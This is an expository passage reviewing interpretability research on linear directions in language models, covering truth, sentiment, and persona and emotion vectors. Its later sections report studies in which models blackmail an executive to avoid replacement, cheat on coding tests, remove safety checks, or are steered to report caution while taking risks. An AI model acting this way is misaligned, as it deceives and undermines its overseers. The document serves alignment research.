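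The same freedom makes it easier to find linearity. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Relabelling is less arbitrary if editing the relabelled concept changes the model's output, so they tested this on 1,000 partial games. In each game, they chose a piece to flip, added the probe's vector for its new owner to the residual stream, and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, while a more complicated edit based on nonlinear probes left 0.12. Erasing a piece instead of flipping it left 0.02.

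This evidence is causal, but the board representation does not explain all of the model's behaviour. Late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where probes can read the whole board. The same edits still work in the second half of the game, so the model may combine the board representation with simpler shortcuts.

### True and false statements

A board game is an easy case because it has exact rules and a few well-defined concepts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a much more abstract concept, truth, in LLaMA-2. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, and added negated versions of some of them.

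They first had to find where the model might represent a statement's truth value. They ran the model on a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and a false one with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". They then copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second and measured how far each copy shifted the model's output toward "TRUE". Some of the most influential activations were at the statement's last word and full stop, so they studied these.

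Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, so they are very unlikely to have relied on the topic. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were detecting probable text. Among negated statements, the probable ones tend to be false. For example, "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some datasets of negated statements, so the models linearly encode something about truth beyond how probable the text is.

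For the causal test, they showed the model two labelled statements and asked for a verdict on a third, which was about a Spanish word. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

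An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. The effect on true statements is defined the same way, with true and false swapped.

| How they found the direction | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
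| Logistic regression, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference in means, comparisons of numbers | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Difference in means, probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The top row is good causal evidence, because a direction found from statements about cities changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish. The bottom row makes it harder to say what the direction represents. A vector for probable text also had a large effect, perhaps because probability and truth correlate at 0.95 among the unnegated Spanish statements in this test. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not fully explain this effect, and that their simple statements cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

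### More than one truth direction

Marks and Tegmark also found that the truth directions for different datasets were not always the same. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two were roughly at right angles by layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions, a result that *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes as its starting point. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their model, an activation is approximately

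a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that depends on polarity. The direction from false to true is then t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions are perpendicular as well. If t_P is longer, a probe trained on affirmative statements classifies negated ones the wrong way round. This may be part of the reason that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on negated facts. Training on both kinds of statement helps because the t_P terms cancel in the average.

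*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains at each layer. By the middle layers, t_G explains more of it than t_P, whose share has fallen, which fits the rotation in the 2023 data. The two-dimensional picture may therefore hold only for one stage of processing. The depth at which truth becomes linearly readable also depends on the task, including whether a statement requires only recalling a fact or several steps of reasoning.

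A general truth direction can also be decoded from newer models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a probe for one at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B and tested it on 200 new statements in 15 models, including fine-tuned versions of Qwen. A random true statement scored higher than a random false one 94 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But when the threshold was set to accept 1% of false statements as true, the probe typically recognised only half of the true ones.

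Even this general direction may not be the best one for editing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. It found some directions that work across all five domains and others that work in only one or a few, and the narrower directions steered models more effectively. "The" truth direction is therefore probably one of several related directions, and which one a researcher finds depends on the training examples.

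### Places and dates

A linear code could also represent a quantity, rather than a two-valued property such as truth. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and creative works, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date from these activations, and compared the probes with small neural networks. The table shows R² for the 70-billion-parameter model on items not used to train the probes. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

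| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Neural network probes did almost no better than linear ones, unlike with black and white in Othello. Still, a linear probe could produce a good map even if the model doesn't encode coordinates. Suppose the model only has a separate direction for each country. A probe could add up these directions, each multiplied by its country's latitude, and do the same for longitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The model would encode only which country each city is in, and the geography would come from the labels used to train the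 probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random predictions score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put left-out countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could instead have features for regions larger than countries.

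The researchers acknowledge that most of these results show only decodability. They looked for causal evidence in individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe directions. In the smallest model, one neuron's activation varies with a work's release date. They fixed its activation at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. The model apparently uses that neuron to date creative works, but the experiment does not show that it uses the whole map.

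### Sentiment

The causal evidence is more thorough for sentiment than for place or time. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. It estimated a sentiment direction from template film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", using five methods, including the difference in means, PCA and logistic regression. Another of the five, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find the direction along which an edit changes the output most. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

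To test causal use, Tigges and colleagues took two reviews of opposite sentiment, with activations a and b at the same position, and replaced only the part of a along the sentiment direction v. For v of length 1, the new activation is

a′ = a + [(b − a) · v]v

This edit uses a value the model produced on a real review, so it is less likely than adding a large vector to create an activation the model would not normally produce. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the DAS direction reversed the verdict on all the template reviews and on 53.5% of real phrases from film reviews. The difference in means reversed 81.8% and 17.4% respectively, and a random direction reversed at most 0.6%. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to change the output, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. But they fitted it on only a few template sentences, so its success on real reviews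 is still impressive.

They also removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer of a larger Pythia model and tested it on reviews it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing sentiment only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, because the model represents the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that truth is represented at the ends of statements, which helps explain why the choice of token matters so much when reading a concept.

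Tigges and colleagues suspect that their sentiment direction is the main component shared by several more specific directions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility by comparing favourable and unfavourable versions of the same event while varying how the text uses sentiment.

### Relations between a subject and an object

A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" links two things, so one direction cannot represent it in the way that it represents sentiment. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map can take a model from any subject to its object. Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation from which the model predicts the object. For each relation, they looked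 for a matrix W and a vector b such that

o ≈ βWs + b

Each entry of W measures how much one coordinate of o changes when one coordinate of s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The constant β corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate the change.

The test covered 47 relations in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used only facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. Country to capital is one of the relations that fit well. Company to chief executive fits poorly, although the model could name the executives in the test, so a model can answer questions about a relation correctly without representing it linearly.

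Editing experiments also provide causal evidence for the maps. To make the model continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet", Hernandez and colleagues solved the equation for the change in s that would produce the activation for "guitar". They counted an edit as successful if the new object became the model's top prediction. These maps are linear in a looser sense than a single steering vector. Adding the same vector to every subject, without a matrix, was much less faithful to the model.

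Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, offer an explanation for why relations differ. They counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations appeared together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose data is public. For the OLMo models, they also counted the pairs seen by each of up to eight points during training. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with how often such edits succeeded. The correlations were weaker for subject frequency alone (0.66) and object frequency alone (0.59).

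In this study, a relation counts as nearly perfectly linear when over 90% of edits succeed. Relations typically reached this level once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. These thresholds depended little on how far training had progressed. Country–capital pairs appear together more often in ordinary text than company–executive pairs.

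This is still a correlation. Frequent pairs also make a model more accurate, and unlike Hernandez and colleagues, this study did not fit the maps only on facts the model knew, so some of the poor maps may reflect poor knowledge. Linear maps also formed for some rarer relations, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

Models can also use linear structure for facts they have just read. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the activation changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. The change encodes the order in which the facts appeared rather than the name, so, as in Othello, the model does not use the label a person would naturally choose. In Qwen2.5-7B, the order explains 66% of the variation between questions in new lists, and the name explains none. For each pair of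 positions, Zhou averaged the change from one to the other over many lists. Adding these vectors to the activation for a question about a new list of four facts made Qwen answer with the intended fact 84% of the time. Vectors for Gemma and Llama models worked 54% and 36% of the time, and random directions almost never worked.

### Why predicting the next token might produce linear structure

None of these models was trained specifically to represent concepts linearly. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token prediction leads them to do so anyway. In their simplified account of language, each token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of these and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. They also assume that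 the training data contains every combination of concepts and that no two combinations share a token.

Their first argument uses the softmax. As in the derivation by Park and colleagues, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" after a context with final activation x are x · (u_queen − u_king). Suppose the model has learned that the odds of female against male are the same for rulers as for people in general, whatever the context, as long as the context leaves gender open. The log-odds of "woman" against "man" are then the same number, so

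x · [(u_queen − u_king) − (u_woman − u_man)] = 0

for every such context x. The two difference vectors can differ only in directions that none of these contexts use. Apart from those directions, gender has a single vector. This condition holds if concepts are independent of one another, but in real text the odds that a person is female depend a great deal on whether the context is about nurses or popes. Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to dependent concepts, with the weaker result that a concept's vectors lie in a subspace of small dimension.

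Their second argument concerns contexts that settle gender, and it doesn't need equal odds. Let f₁ be the final activation for a context that calls for a female word, f₀ the one for a context that calls for a male word, and Δ the difference between the output vectors of a female word and its male counterpart. Training on these contexts reduces a loss like

exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

This never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making Δ longer. Each step adds a combination of f₁ and −f₀, and eventually the starting value of Δ becomes negligible. The direction of Δ approaches the one that best separates f₁ from f₀, which is the same for "queen" and "king" as for "woman" and "man". The proof assumes that f₁ and f₀ are fixed, that this part of the loss is isolated from the rest of training, and that training continues forever. Real models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem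 gives a reason to expect linearity but doesn't guarantee it.

### How the directions line up during training

In practice, directions seldom align perfectly. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives exact equations for how this alignment changes over time in a very simple network. The data has two binary concepts, shape and colour. The abstraction score is the cosine between the vector from circle to square among red objects and the same vector among blue objects.

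Each of these vectors is the sum of a shared part and a part that reverses between red and blue. If these parts are perpendicular and ν is the squared length of the reversing part divided by that of the shared part, the cosine is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

This is the same geometry as in the truth experiments, with polarity in place of colour. The inputs have a ratio ν_x and the targets, which the network learns to predict, have a ratio ν_y. At the end of training, the score in the hidden layer is

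α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y))

For example, if the two shape vectors are perpendicular in the inputs, then ν_x = 1. If the targets are nearly regular, with ν_y = 0.04, the network ends with α = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Alignment is perfect only if the inputs or the targets are perfectly regular. Imperfect alignment also makes probes transfer less well. Suppose there is enough noise that a shape probe trained on red objects would misclassify 2% of blue ones at α = 1. With the same noise, it would misclassify about 16% at α = 0.5.

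The exact solution requires a two-layer network with no nonlinearities, squared error instead of the next-token loss, an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer, and symmetry between the classes. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to deeper and nonlinear networks. They prove that alignment is weaker after two common types of nonlinearity than before them, and report signs of this in Gemma 4, a language model. Removing nonlinearities from that model made linear probes generalise better. Their theory is therefore more useful for predicting when a probe will fail than a theorem about perfect alignment, but nobody has derived comparable equations for the training of a transformer language model.

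### Regularities in the text

Other explanations start from the statistics of language. GloVe, for instance, fits its word vectors so that the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector matches the logarithm of how often the two words appear together, apart from constants for each word. If the ratio of "queen" to "king" alongside "she" is the same as the ratio of "woman" to "man", and the two ratios also match for other context words, the vector from "king" to "queen" must match the vector from "man" to "woman". The algebra is the same as in the log-odds argument by Jiang and colleagues, who note the similarity. Zhou cites more recent work that derives the geometry of concepts in language models from co-occurrence statistics and their symmetries.

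These accounts assume that the ratios are regular and that the model has seen enough text to learn them. We should therefore expect linear structure for some concepts and not others, and frequency could matter because counts of rare pairs are noisy. This fits the results on factual relations, but Merullo and colleagues did not change any training data. They suggest adjusting the data to meet particular frequency thresholds as a way to control models, which would also test whether frequency causes linear structure.

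### The middle-layer puzzle

The softmax argument, like the theorems of Park and colleagues, applies only to the last layer, because many nonlinear steps separate a middle layer's activations from the probabilities. Yet linear structure is often clearest in the middle layers. Sentiment directions fitted on template reviews transferred best to real reviews near the middle of the model, and Zhou's vectors work in the late-middle layers. Lee and colleagues add that researchers have found nonlinear encodings most often in the last layer.

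In some experiments, probe accuracy does not decline after the middle of the model. Accuracy for place and time rises through the first half and then levels off. In the Othello model, probes still recover the board with 99.5% accuracy at the last depth tested. The puzzle is therefore both why linear structure appears so early and why it later weakens for some concepts.

One possible reason linear structure appears early is that it is convenient for later layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a matrix multiplication can easily pick out a different set of linear features for each neuron. This argument would apply at every layer except the last, but it is informal, and Lee and colleagues describe a similar proposal, that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation, as largely speculative.

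The later decline may occur because the last layer has to encode which token comes next, and a review's sentiment may have little to do with that if the next word is "the". If so, the decline should be smaller when the next token depends on the concept, as legal moves in Othello depend on the board. Nobody has yet turned this explanation into a theory that predicts the best layer for a given concept, so researchers who want to read or steer honesty still have to find the layer by trial and error.

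## Do character traits and emotions behave like directions?

Truth and sentiment are properties of a text, but a character trait is a disposition, so its direction has to apply to behaviour across many situations. Researchers have reported such directions for malice, flattery, desperation and the general character of a chatbot. In many of their tests, a second language model grades what the first one writes, so a vector can score well even if it changes only how the model talks and not what it does.

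### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic automated the search for trait directions. Their four-step pipeline starts from a trait's name and a short written description.

1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts). One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its opposite. The language model also writes questions that give the trait a chance to show, and a guide for scoring the answers.
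2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Another language model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that did not follow their prompt.
4. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers. The persona vector is the difference in means between answers with the trait and answers without it.

They tested the method on malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models. Adding a trait's vector made the trait more common in answers to new questions, and subtracting the vector made it less common. For monitoring, they scored the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This score predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, but it was less reliable for small differences between prompts than for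 telling apart prompts that clearly encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it.

The vectors also helped to predict what fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, would do to a model's character. For each prompt x in a dataset, let y be the answer in the data and y₀ the answer the model would have given anyway. If a(x, y) is the average activation over an answer and v is the persona vector, the predictor is the average over the dataset of

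[a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)] · v

A large value means the data shows more of the trait than the model's own answers do. Datasets with larger values shifted the models further toward the trait, and the same calculation could flag individual examples.

To prevent a shift, Chen and colleagues added the vector during training, which pushed the model toward the unwanted trait, and removed it afterwards. If the added vector already makes malicious answers more probable, gradient descent needs to change the weights less to produce them. The trained models shifted less, and they kept more of their general ability than models steered away from the trait after training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes persona vectors among its methods for monitoring and suppressing traits.

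These results are most convincing for sycophancy and hallucination, because a flattering or invented answer is an instance of the behaviour. The evidence is weaker for malice, because a model that gives malicious answers might not act maliciously when given a task.

Later studies have found that some traits fit this picture better than others. *PERSONA* (2026) made vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Trait scores rose steadily with steering strength, and opposite traits had vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions. But the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" were similar, probably because writers often describe anxious people as inattentive. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that its Big Five vectors worked well as probes, but when they were used for steering, explicit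 descriptions of personality in the prompt consistently overrode them.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorted traits into those a model shows by default, those that steering can bring out, and those that resist steering. For one resistant trait, the standard pipeline found no direction, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked. Failing to extract a vector therefore does not show that a model lacks the trait. The paper also argues against comparing persona vectors to sliders, partly because two steerable traits can interfere when combined.

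### Narrow training that changes general character

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in areas unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as recommending a hitman to someone tired of their husband. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. In GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers was about 50%.

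Neither training on secure code nor training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, had this effect. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples as well as from the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the change inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions to find which became more active after fine-tuning, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly.

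The strongest of these, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the test for malicious answers still scored 0%. The test detected misalignment only when more of the data was bad.

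Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes some of the bad ones more active. This fits the data efficiently, but those characters also do other bad things. If the proposal is right, different kinds of bad data should push models in similar directions, and Soligo and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that they do. Wang and colleagues report that a difference-in-means vector from one misaligned model made an aligned model misaligned, and that removing the direction improved many other misaligned models.

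Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether separate fine-tunes also share the components that write to such a direction. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the activation toward the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers before and after the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model.

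| Training data | Before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The causal effect is large, but the test used only nine prompts, and the three models started from the same weights. The researchers also computed all three directions from the same answer pairs, which the medical model wrote. This could make the models look more alike than they are.

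There can be more than one shared direction. The ten directions in GPT-4o produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a direction for satire led to factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety in four open models. The three strongest directions in Gemma 2 led to fantasies of being worshipped, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. The directions that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. Similarly, an early study found a direction along which refusal of harmful requests varies, and later work found several.

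### The assistant axis

Chatbots normally speak as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where this character lies among the others a model can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, then averaged the activations for each role and applied PCA to the averages. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and its ranking of the roles was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default character lay close to one end.

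The assistant axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to say they had lived a human life or to give themselves a new name. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, but under steering it called itself "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the model to play a character willing to give them. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time.

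The models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues applied a conditional edit that they call activation capping. For an axis v of length 1 and a minimum score τ, the edit is

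a′ = a − min(a · v − τ, 0) v

If τ is 6, an activation that scores 4 moves up to 6, while one that scores 8 does not change. Applying this edit across several layers reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

The axis measures how far the model is from its usual character, but not which character it has adopted. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet the model is much more likely to give harmful answers as a demon. Across all roles, distance correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (absolute correlation between 0.39 and 0.52).

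### Emotion concepts in Claude

In a short study within their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues found directions for several emotions and showed that steering along them could change how often a model refused requests. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The vector for an emotion was the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. The researchers then removed from the vectors the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

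The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, even when the text names no emotion. When a user said that they felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, increasing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the score for "terrified" in the model's later layers. The two main axes along which the vectors vary correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as in studies of people, and together account for about 41% of the variation. The researchers did not find this structure surprising, since even the words for emotions might give a similar pattern.

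The causal tests are more informative because some of them measured actions. In one, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical length of an activation raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to zero.

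In another test, Claude had coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. It could admit this or cheat, for example by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. As the strength of the "desperate" vector rose from −0.1 to +0.1, cheating rose from about 5% to 70%.

However, an emotion's effect on behaviour can depend on how strongly the model is pushed toward it and on which behaviour is measured. A small push toward anger increased blackmail, but a larger one reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair instead. Adding the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating but increased flattery, and subtracting it made the model harsh. Using calm as a general safety control could therefore improve one disposition while making another worse.

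Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns do not show that Claude feels anything. The vectors track the emotion most relevant to the current passage, whoever it belongs to, rather than a lasting mood. They are nearly the same for the user, the assistant and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The researchers also looked for a vector for an emotion that a speaker has but is not expressing. The probe they trained did well on held-out dialogues, but in ordinary documents it was most active on passages with little emotional content.

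### What models say about risk and what they do

Persona vectors would be more useful if changing a model's description of itself also changed its actions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by measuring both under the same edit in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks designed for people. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over when some of them lose money, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with a Big Five questionnaire and another about willingness to take risks.

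They made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by source:

- instructions to take or avoid risks in one of the gambling tasks;
- the model's own choices, comparing situations in which it favoured more or less risk;
- descriptions of risk-takers, including a vector made with the persona-vector recipe;
- Big Five profiles associated with risk-taking in people, with no mention of risk.

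For each vector, the researchers compared the results of adding and subtracting it. The table shows the median effects, in units of the standard deviation of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 units from the random average in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Effect on gambling | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
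| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five questionnaire, 33.4 on the risk questionnaire |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors derived from trait descriptions and personality profiles passed 31 of 40 tests on self-report and none of the 40 on gambling. Vectors derived from the model's own choices passed all 16 gambling tests but had little effect on self-report. Increasing the vectors' strength did not change this pattern.

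Task instructions seemed to be the exception because they affected both, but an instruction such as "flip as many cards as possible" is a request for a large number as well as for risk. The researchers removed the parts of each vector along twelve directions for surface cues such as quantity words. After this, the vectors from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on gambling, while those from the model's own choices kept 74%.

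The vectors that change gambling are also nearly perpendicular to those that change self-report. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed any overlap between the two kinds, the remaining vectors kept 92 to 102% of their effect. They could even combine the two. If B is a vector for behaviour, S is one for self-report and β sets the balance between them, then

v = (1 − β)B + βS

pushes both the same way, and replacing S with −S pushes them apart. The second version made what the models reported and what they did move in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model sound more cautious while it took more risks.

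None of the nine methods, including those based on behaviour, produced a vector that reliably changed risk-taking in general. A vector made from choices in one gambling task kept just 7% of its effect in the other, so it captures how the model plays that one game. A persona vector tested only on what a model writes about itself should be described as a vector for self-description until someone also tests it on decisions.

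The study covers one trait in fairly small models, and each decision is a single choice, read from the probabilities of the possible answers. It does not show that other traits split in the same way. In Claude, a much larger model, the emotion vectors changed behavior over many steps.

### A trait, a role or a style of talk?

Several findings support an alternative reading, that these vectors change only a model's style. The toxic persona direction makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and many of the other directions that control misalignment involve sarcasm. When Lu and colleagues pushed three models very far from the assistant persona, two of them began to write mystical, poetic prose. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their misalignment direction may partly encode differences in content or style.

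Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the directions behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so the format or phrasing must matter as well as the subject.

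But style cannot explain all the results, because in two cases the direction goes with a change in decisions that the tone of the text does not reveal. When the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat on a coding task, the text showed no clear sign of desperation. OpenAI's researchers found that the toxic persona was more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on code. That model gave no malicious answers on their main test, but it was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

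A better explanation is that the vectors change which character the model is playing, or that character's state of mind. If so, the directions should exist before a company trains the model to be an assistant, because the original training text is full of characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy at that stage. The assistant axis also works in models without that training, making them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. The character should also be able to change quickly, and Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis.

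A model can have a disposition even when it is playing a role, because a model that plays a desperate character may really send the blackmail email. The disposition is how readily the model takes up the role without a steering vector, so adding a vector makes the model play the role without changing the disposition. Fine-tuning on insecure code does change a disposition, because afterwards an ordinary question is enough to bring out the malicious character.

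The risk-taking results are hard to explain even in terms of roles. A model that had fully taken on the role of a risk-taker should gamble like one as well as describe itself as one. Perhaps the trait descriptions let these small models talk about the role without acting it out. To test whether larger models show the same gap between self-description and behavior, researchers could add the "desperate" vector to Claude, ask it how desperate it is, and compare its answers with how often it cheats.

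## Which concepts do not fit a single direction?

In the risk-taking experiments, no single vector changed the trait in general. Some much simpler concepts don't fit a single direction because a line cannot reproduce the relations between their values, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week.

### Days on a line and on a circle

Suppose a model stored the days of the week along one direction, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on up to Sunday at 6. "Three days after" would mean adding 3. This takes Monday to Thursday, but it takes Saturday from 5 to 8, where there is no day. The model would have to add 3 for some days and subtract 4 for others. The line also puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, even though they are neighbours.

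If the days are spaced 51.4 degrees apart around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, "three days after" is a turn of 154.3 degrees. Saturday, at 257.1 degrees, moves to 411.4, which is the same as 51.4, the position of Tuesday. The same rotation works for every day. It requires two dimensions, but a network can do it in a single linear step because a rotation is multiplication by a fixed matrix.

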